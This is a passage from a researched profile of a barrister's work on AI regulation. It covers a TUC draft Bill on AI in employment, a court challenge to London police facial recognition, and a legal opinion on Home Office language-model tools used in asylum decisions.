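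In late 2021 the UN human rights office and the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, an independent expert, commissioned the barristers to examine how AI affects disabled people. The rapporteur's report went before a UN body on 14 March 2022. This was almost certainly the Human Rights Council, which receives such reports, although Cloisters names the Human Rights Committee. It is unclear how much of the report came from the barristers' work.

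They had already looked at one such problem for the TUC. Some employers used software that scored video interviews partly by the candidate's face and voice, and it could mark down someone who was deaf or had had a stroke. The barristers thought the employer might have to offer an interview with a person instead, as a reasonable adjustment. But a candidate given only a low score would struggle to show that disability was the reason.

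In 2022 Allen and Masters advised Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on "legislative coherence", which presumably meant how well laws on AI fit together. Masters also took part in a workshop on employment at CENELEC, a European standards body then working on technical standards for AI. In early 2023 the pair finished a project for the same department on regulating AI through broad principles, and a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI. Cloisters lists these projects but doesn't give their findings.

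The government's white paper of March 2023 proposed no new AI law and asked existing regulators to apply broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields. Allen and Masters soon criticised this approach in public. Cloisters' *Update on AI in the workplace* describes an article in which they urged the UK to give up its "light touch" and adopt laws closer to the EU's.

### "Robojudge"

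The pair made the argument to other barristers in the January 2024 issue of Counsel, beginning with AI in the courts. They would welcome an app that could find the important evidence in ten thick files within minutes, or one that gave the public accurate legal advice. But they objected to "Robojudge", a machine that decides cases, which the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos had discussed in a lecture.

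Allen and Masters argued that such a machine could not explain its decisions and that its developers would not understand how it worked. Even if a claimant's race were not entered, the machine could infer it from other information and use it. People might also trust the result simply because it came from a computer, a tendency known as automation bias.

They wrote that Robojudge did not exist, but that employers were already using its predecessors to choose whom to hire, discipline and dismiss. Their example was Amazon, which in 2015 tested software trained on the CVs of people it had already hired. Most were men, and the software came to favour men, so Amazon dropped it. Allen and Masters had pointed out the same danger in their first article on discriminatory software.

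The article's claim that technology could not yet use discretion and judgement as people do is now dated. It fairly described the scoring tools of 2023, but AI models have since become much better at reasoning about unusual cases. The article's objection to unexplained decisions is stronger, because a losing party needs to know the reasons in order to appeal, however capable the judge is.

### The draft Bill of 2024

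The article ended by reporting that the TUC had asked the two barristers to draft a law. They had advised against this route in 2021, but the promised Employment Bill had not arrived and the government had since ruled out AI legislation. In September 2023 the TUC set up a taskforce under Kate Bell, its assistant general secretary, and Gina Neff of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. When the Bill was published on 18 April 2024, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2024) reported that an advisory committee of politicians, unions, academics, and technology and personnel bodies had met three times. According to Cloisters, two more of its barristers, Grace Corby and Jon Cook, helped with the drafting.

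Cloisters also said the Bill was the first time lawyers had turned ethical concerns about AI into real rules for the workplace. This was an exaggeration, because New York City already required employers to have some hiring software audited for bias, and a month earlier the European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act, which includes rules on recruitment systems.

*Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024) bases most of its rules on "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect on them. The wording comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Bill also covers decisions that AI merely supports. Decisions about recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline and dismissal all count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. The rules would therefore cover a supermarket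 that uses AI to set shift times. They would not cover filtering a spreadsheet, or using AI to decide how many bottles a factory makes, provided that nobody's hours change as a result.

Before using AI for a high-risk decision, an employer would have to assess the risks. The assessment would describe the system, its data and its logic, the dangers to workers' rights and the measures to remove them. The employer would have to share it with staff and discuss their concerns at least a month before the system started. It would also have to consult any recognised union and try to reach agreement. It would repeat all this every year, and check how often the system had made mistakes, how often a person had changed its decisions and how it had affected different groups.

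The Bill would also bar employers from making high-risk decisions against people using software that reads their emotions. From the first day of employment, a dismissal would be automatically unfair if its main reason was unfair reliance on AI. Employees would gain a right to ignore work messages outside their hours, which has little to do with AI but was among the 2021 recommendations.

### A rejected applicant under the Bill

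Suppose a woman applies for an engineering job at a company that has bought software to score CVs, and she is rejected the same evening. The company must already have assessed the software and consulted its staff. It did not have to consult job applicants, although the software affects them most. She can look at the company's register, which says what the system is for and what kind of data it uses. But the company has three months to add a new system to the register, so if she applied soon after the software was introduced, it may not be listed yet.

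She then has three months to ask for an explanation. The company must reply within 28 days, in plain language, and say how the decision affected her personally. She can also ask, within six months, for a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision. She should ask for the explanation first, because the company does not have to explain a decision it has already reconsidered.

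A bigger problem is that the company can refuse a human review if giving an explanation is not reasonably practicable. The drafters seem to have copied this exception from the section on explanations, where it makes more sense. The applicant could therefore lose her right to a human review when she needs it most, because nobody understood the software.

If the company ignores her, she can go to an employment tribunal, where the company has to prove that it complied. The tribunal can award compensation, including for injury to her feelings, and recommend changes. The draft leaves the maximum award blank.

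She may also suspect that the software marked her down because she is a woman. Under the present law, a rejection email alone would not shift the burden of proof to the company. Under the Bill, she would only have to allege that the company had discriminated by relying on AI, and the company would have to prove that it had not. Her suspicion would be plausible. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit of AI recruitment tools, which found that some let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and others guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names.

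A company that does not understand its software will rarely be able to prove that the software is fair. The Bill therefore offers another defence, which applies if the company did not build or modify the system, audited it for discrimination before using it, and had safeguards afterwards, including checks on how staff used it. In the drafters' example, software that an employer cannot explain repeatedly puts a woman on inferior projects. Her claim fails because the employer had audited the software and reviewed its effects each year.

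The applicant could lose in the same way even if the software did discriminate. The Bill says that she may still have a claim against others, such as the developer, but it does not create one. This was a retreat from 2021, when Allen and Masters wanted everyone in the chain to be liable. The Bill would also protect a manager who relied on the software "to any extent" from personal liability, even if the software was one of five things he considered and his own prejudice was another.

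### Objections and the fate of the Bill

The drafters had tried to meet employers' likely objections in advance. In 2021 they had accepted that employers often cannot know how bought-in software works, and that unworkable rules would meet resistance. The audit defence was their main answer. Ministers could also relax some of the duties for employers with fewer than ten staff. To address developers' worries about innovation, the Bill would suspend chosen rules during supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes. Most of the Bill would take effect only after two years, to give everyone time to prepare.

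These concessions would not have satisfied every employer. A firm with twenty staff would get no relief and would have to repeat the assessment and consultation every year, even for a tool that only planned its shifts. The audit defence would also be hard to use, because the employer would have to audit every stage of the system's development, including how the developer gathered its data. Few buyers could do that themselves, so most would have to rely on certificates and official guidance that did not yet exist.

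The government's objection was more basic, because it did not want a new law. The law firm CMS's note on the Bill, *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable?*, explains that ministers had left the matter to existing regulators but expected to need legislation eventually. Allen and Masters replied, in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, that "legal rules and strong regulation are urgently necessary". The TUC (2024) argued that almost everyone already supported values such as transparency and consultation, and that the Bill turned them into rights. This answers the white paper well, because a worker cannot take an employer to a tribunal for ignoring a principle.

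The Bill did not win the government's support. *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, noted this but said the Bill could prove influential. The Bill appears never to have been introduced in Parliament. The published text carries the words "as introduced", but they are part of the standard layout, and the space for the sponsor's name is blank.

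Labour won the general election three months later and passed a large Employment Rights Act in 2025, but left out the Bill's rules on AI. The right to human intervention in that year's data protection reform covers only solely automated decisions, so it may not help an applicant whom a recruiter rejects because of a computer's score. In July 2026 the TUC (2026) was still calling for workers to have a meaningful say in how employers use AI, and by December the Bill was still only a proposal.

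### Parliament's 2026 report

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, also asked the government for an AI Bill, after examining AI for more than a year. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the existing law "patchy and confused". The harms it listed included software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good cause, much as happened to the woman with the doctor's note.

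The committee and the TUC's drafters agreed that people often do not know when AI affects them and cannot get redress when it harms them. Both wanted to regulate AI according to its risks and to ban some uses. The committee's plan covered all of society and included a new regulator, while the TUC's Bill dealt only with work and relied on existing regulators and tribunals.

They also differed on who should be responsible. The committee complained that powerful technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and said the duty to prevent harm should fall on those best able to prevent it. The TUC's Bill put nearly all its duties on employers. On this point the committee was closer to what Allen and Masters recommended in 2021 than to what they drafted in 2024.

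There is no evidence that the Bill influenced the committee. It is unclear whether Masters or Allen gave evidence to the inquiry, which held ten public hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. Others were making similar proposals by then. One submission, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026), also contained a proposal for a reversed burden of proof.

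### Recognition for the AI work

Masters has received much less formal recognition for her work on AI than for her employment practice. The 2021 CogX shortlisting, which she shared with Allen, appears to be her only award nomination for AI work. Her other awards and rankings, including her 2024 listing as a "Thought Leader" in Who's Who Legal, are for employment law, although Cloisters now lists technology first among her practice areas.

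## Challenges to police and Home Office use of AI, 2025 and 2026

Britain has no general law on AI, so challenges to the state's use of it have to rely on human rights, equality and data protection law. Masters worked on two such challenges in 2025 and 2026. She represented the Equality and Human Rights Commission in a court case about police facial recognition, which the police won, and advised a campaign group on software that the Home Office uses in asylum cases.

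### The cameras at London Bridge

London's Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition since 2016. Officers set up cameras in a public place and load a watchlist of people they are looking for. Software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, compares it with the faces on the watchlist and scores the similarity. If a score passes a threshold, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If no score does, the system deletes the numbers at once and blurs the face on the screen.

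On 23 February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge station picked out Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers who stopped Thompson doubted that they had the right man but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They ended the questioning after checking his brother's record and seeing a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that supports him, says they held him for almost half an hour.

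False alerts are rare compared with the number of faces scanned. From January to early September 2024 there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts were false. The police raised the threshold that July, and none of the 453 alerts in the last months of the year was false. There were 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. But a higher threshold does not control what officers do after an alert, and in Thompson's case they carried on despite their doubts.

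Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began their claim in May 2024. The police then published a rewritten policy on 11 September and settled the original claim by paying Thompson. The court therefore had to decide only whether the new policy was lawful, not whether the stop had been.

### The Commission's case

In July 2025 the court allowed the Commission to intervene with limited written submissions and a witness statement. Masters, a member of the Commission's panel of counsel, acted for it, leading Joshua Jackson of Doughty Street Chambers. The Commission accepted that responsible use of the technology could help prevent crime, but wanted clear rules and a stronger justification for using the cameras at protests.

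The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, free expression and peaceful assembly. The police may interfere with these rights only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and the more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be. In *Bridges*, the 2020 case about South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal had treated facial recognition as more intrusive than keeping ordinary photographs but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints and DNA. Masters and Jackson asked the court to treat it as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had, which would have subjected the police policy to a stricter test.

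They argued that the technology now allowed mass surveillance, took sensitive data from people who were not suspected of anything, and could deter people from protesting. Thompson's experience showed how serious a mistake could be. According to the Commission's statistician, the police had scanned about 1.7 million people in 130 deployments over eight months, using watchlists that averaged 15,537 names. On average, the cameras identified 0.06% of the people on the list, or about nine per deployment.

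Cloisters' *EHRC Intervenes in Judicial Review* said the Commission would also draw on the EU's AI Act, which it said classes police use of the technology as "high risk". This understates the Act, which bans police from using live recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims or people suspected of serious crimes.

The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled on the kind of abuse the Commission feared. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the metro. The court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. Masters and Schona Jolly KC wrote about the ruling that July. The ruling was of limited help in London because it depended on whether Russia needed to use such methods against a peaceful protester,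 and Thompson and Carlo, in their own case, did not ask the court to decide whether the London cameras were necessary or proportionate.

### Why the police won

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They asked whether the policy gave officers so much discretion that its scope depended in practice on "the will of those who apply it". Wide discretion did not make the policy unlawful as long as the rules stopped officers from acting on whim or malice.

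South Wales Police had lost in 2020 partly because its rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. The London policy covers both. Officers may use the cameras in "hotspots" for crime or missing people, to protect major events and infrastructure, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that part of London. The watchlist for a crime hotspot can include people suspected of the kinds of crime common there. The authorising officer must refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would work.

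The claimants said this still let the police put cameras in almost any busy place. Their expert, a professor of operational research, estimated that the rules on hotspots covered 62% of London, counting only roads and paths. The police calculated that the hotspots where they could use cameras covered only 7.6% of the city. The judges refused to admit the professor's evidence, because a policy can cover most of a city and still have clear rules. This is right on the test they were applying, since a rule allowing cameras in every street would be clear. Such a rule might well be disproportionate, but the claimants had not argued that.

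The judges' answer to another objection is less convincing. A hotspot's watchlist can include people wanted by the courts or suspected of serious crime, even if they have no connection with the area. Dan Squires KC, for the claimants, pointed out that someone who lives and offends in south-west London could be on a list used in the north-east. The judges replied that extra names on a list made no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by, as long as the police could use it to locate some people. But the judges had earlier quoted tests in which the software falsely matched about one face in 60,000 when the list had 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. Longer lists therefore put more innocent people at risk of being stopped, although the police have raised the threshold for a match since those tests.

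There was also evidence that the police had used the same watchlist in different places. The judges agreed this may have happened, but said it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful.

The Commission's arguments also failed. The judges did not accept that the technology, or anything else that mattered, was very different from what it had been in *Bridges*. The software still took a picture, turned it into data and looked for a match, without any physical contact. The judges declined to consider how governments might use it in future. They also found parts of the Commission's witness statement too vague, and said its concerns about protests might be important but were not relevant to the question before them.

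Masters and Jackson's argument about scale was stronger than their argument about changes in the technology, but *Bridges* counted against both. The Court of Appeal had said that the effect on each passer-by was negligible and did not become weightier because many others were affected. But under the London policy's guidance to officers, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

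### Discrimination and the planned appeal

Thompson feared that the police would use the cameras most in areas with large Black communities. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the test of legality, but said that Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" the point. The claimants did not rely on the public sector equality duty, although the police had lost *Bridges* partly on that ground.

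That argument would have been harder to win in London. Unlike South Wales Police, the Metropolitan Police had commissioned bias tests from the National Physical Laboratory. According to a police witness, the tests found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or sex, and nobody challenged her account. But even accurate cameras can burden one group more than others if the police mostly use them where that group lives. The case left this question open, and Masters could not have settled it herself, because an intervener normally has to keep to the issues the parties raise.

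William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, called the neglect of discrimination a missed opportunity. He also regretted that the court had not considered whether the police needed the technology. His criticism is fair, though the claimants had some reason to be selective, because the Court of Appeal had rejected the argument on proportionality in *Bridges* but accepted the one about unclear rules.

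Page's other concern was permanent cameras. The judges had refused to speculate about them, although the police had recently installed some in Croydon, in south London. Two months later the police announced plans to mount cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people had passed the Croydon cameras in six months, leading to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people.

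Thompson said he intended to appeal. According to Big Brother Watch, Carlo wants the appeal to limit the technology to the most serious cases. That would be hard to achieve through an appeal on the same grounds, because a court could require clearer rules without limiting the cameras to serious crime. There appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

### Two AI tools for asylum cases

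In 2019, Allen and Masters examined the Home Office's automated checks on European citizens. They later wrote an opinion with Jackson on its use of AI in asylum cases for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* is dated 22 February 2026 and came out in March. It is advice to a campaigning client, not a court ruling. The barristers relied on public information, and the Home Office did not present its side as it would in court.

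To qualify as a refugee, a person needs a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion, political opinion or sexuality. A Home Office official decides this mainly from an interview with the applicant and from government notes on the applicant's country. One AI tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, summarises the interview transcript, which can be more than 50 pages long. The other, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about the country notes.

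The Home Office had 62,171 cases waiting at the end of September 2025 and wants faster decisions. It estimated from its pilots that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool 37 minutes. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from June 2026, says the search tool was fully in use from July 2025 and the summaries from April 2026, so the barristers were wrong to write in February as if both had already been rolled out. According to the briefing, both tools use GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

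### How an error could go unnoticed

The barristers cited research showing that language models can neglect the middle of a long text and miss what a speaker only implies. Newer models are better at both, but the research is from 2024, so it is a reasonable guide to GPT-4o. Suppose a gay man tells his interviewer, halfway through a long account, that the police visited his cousin's shop and asked about "his friend", by which he means that they had found out about his relationship. Software with these weaknesses could leave this out of the summary.

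The official reads the summary, which has no page references to the transcript. She then uses the search tool to check whether gay men are at risk in that country. Its answer is that prosecutions are rare, but it omits a warning in the notes about police violence. She concludes that the authorities have never taken an interest in him and refuses his claim.

The man can get the transcript and a written decision, but not the summary or the search tool's answer. He does not know that the official used AI. He may notice that the decision leaves out the visit to the shop, and he can usually appeal to a tribunal. But he cannot correct the summary before the official decides, and he may never learn where the mistake came from.

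The official would catch the omission if she read the whole transcript carefully, and the Home Office says officials still have to review the transcript. The barristers doubted that officials would always read it all, because doing so would save them little time. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what officials do. A summary could also save time after a full reading, when the official writes up the decision.

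The barristers suggested a safer tool that would index the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture, so that the official would go back to the applicant's own words. They were less persuasive when they asked why an AI search was any better than the ordinary "find" function, which misses passages that express the same idea in different words.

### The pilot figures

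During the pilot, 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate. This figure is worrying but hard to interpret, because the Home Office has not explained how it measured accuracy or whether the software invented facts, left them out or got them wrong. Some of the errors may have been trivial. The Home Office also did not say what error rate it would accept.

The figure for the search tool is weaker still, because it measures what officials thought of the answers. In a survey, 5% of users were not confident that the tool was accurate, but an official who trusts a wrong answer counts as confident. The Open Rights Group briefing says that 23% of caseworkers "lacked full confidence" in the outputs, a group that may include people who were fairly confident.

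The Home Office published its own evaluation in April 2025 and found no effect on the quality of decisions. But according to the Open Rights Group opinion, the Home Office seems to have checked only whether officials with and without the tools reached similar proportions of each outcome. If bad summaries led to one wrongful refusal and one wrongful grant, the proportions would stay the same. The Home Office also acknowledged that the pilot of the summaries was too small to test fully for different effects on different groups. It recommended fixing any known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring the tools afterwards.

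### What the barristers thought was unlawful

The barristers assessed the tools against the government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025. Under the Playbook, departments should understand AI's limitations, keep meaningful human control, consider simpler tools and be open with the public. The barristers concluded that the Home Office either was not following it or had published too little to show that it was. They did not think the Playbook as a whole was legally binding, but expected courts to use it when deciding whether a department had acted reasonably and fairly.

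The one practice they called "likely to be unlawful" was the failure to tell applicants about the AI. In their view, fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it is using AI, explain how and show them the output. Their case is strongest for the interview summaries, because applicants are best placed to correct summaries of their own interviews. The Home Office could reply that a summary is like an official's private notes, which applicants do not normally see before a decision, but an official who relies on a summary, unlike one who writes notes, may not have heard or read the interview.

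The barristers were almost as firm on data protection. They said the Home Office will break the law if the summaries contain inaccurate personal data, if it does not tell applicants about the tool, or if it does not let them see and correct the output. The Home Office has said it does not tell applicants, so on the barristers' view it is already in breach. The law has an exemption for cases where these rights would harm immigration control, but the barristers could not see how it would apply.

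A public body must make reasonable enquiries before it acts, and the barristers thought this duty was especially demanding in asylum cases. They said the Home Office should measure the tools' errors, test them for bias, check their effect on decisions, consider alternatives and keep monitoring them. It did not appear to have done enough, which they said put it at "significant risk" of breaking the law. They saw a similar risk that officials would overlook important evidence or base decisions on factual mistakes.

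Article 3 of the European Convention forbids the government from sending anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, and requires a rigorous assessment of that risk. The barristers thought that leaving the decision to AI would breach Article 3, and that using the present tools probably would too without adequate safeguards, including a robust appeals process.

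They were more cautious still about the public sector equality duty. The Home Office carried out an equality assessment for the pilots but refused to publish it, so they could not be satisfied that it had met the duty, though the refusal alone does not prove a breach. They also noted that many Equality Act provisions do not apply to immigration, which limits the discrimination arguments that Masters and Allen had used elsewhere.

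The Open Rights Group briefing simplified the opinion by saying it had found the tools "likely unlawful". The barristers reached that conclusion about keeping applicants uninformed, not about every use of the tools.

### The Home Office's response

In its evaluation, the Home Office said the tools "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". It gave the same reason for not telling applicants about the summaries. This does not fully answer the barristers' concern, because a summary can influence the person making the decision. The Home Office also refused to release the instructions it gives the summary tool, citing cyber security and possible abuse.

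According to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office confirmed in response to an April 2026 parliamentary question that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The Home Office may have meant only that the pilots came too early to follow the Playbook, but the Playbook was more than a year old when the summaries came into general use. The group also reports that a minister pointed to a general AI training course for staff, and that the only oversight was an inbox for officials' feedback.

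The group has asked the government to suspend both tools, publish the assessments and offer remedies to people whose cases were affected. The barristers expected that judges would eventually have to decide many of these questions, but it is unclear whether anyone has brought a case about either tool.
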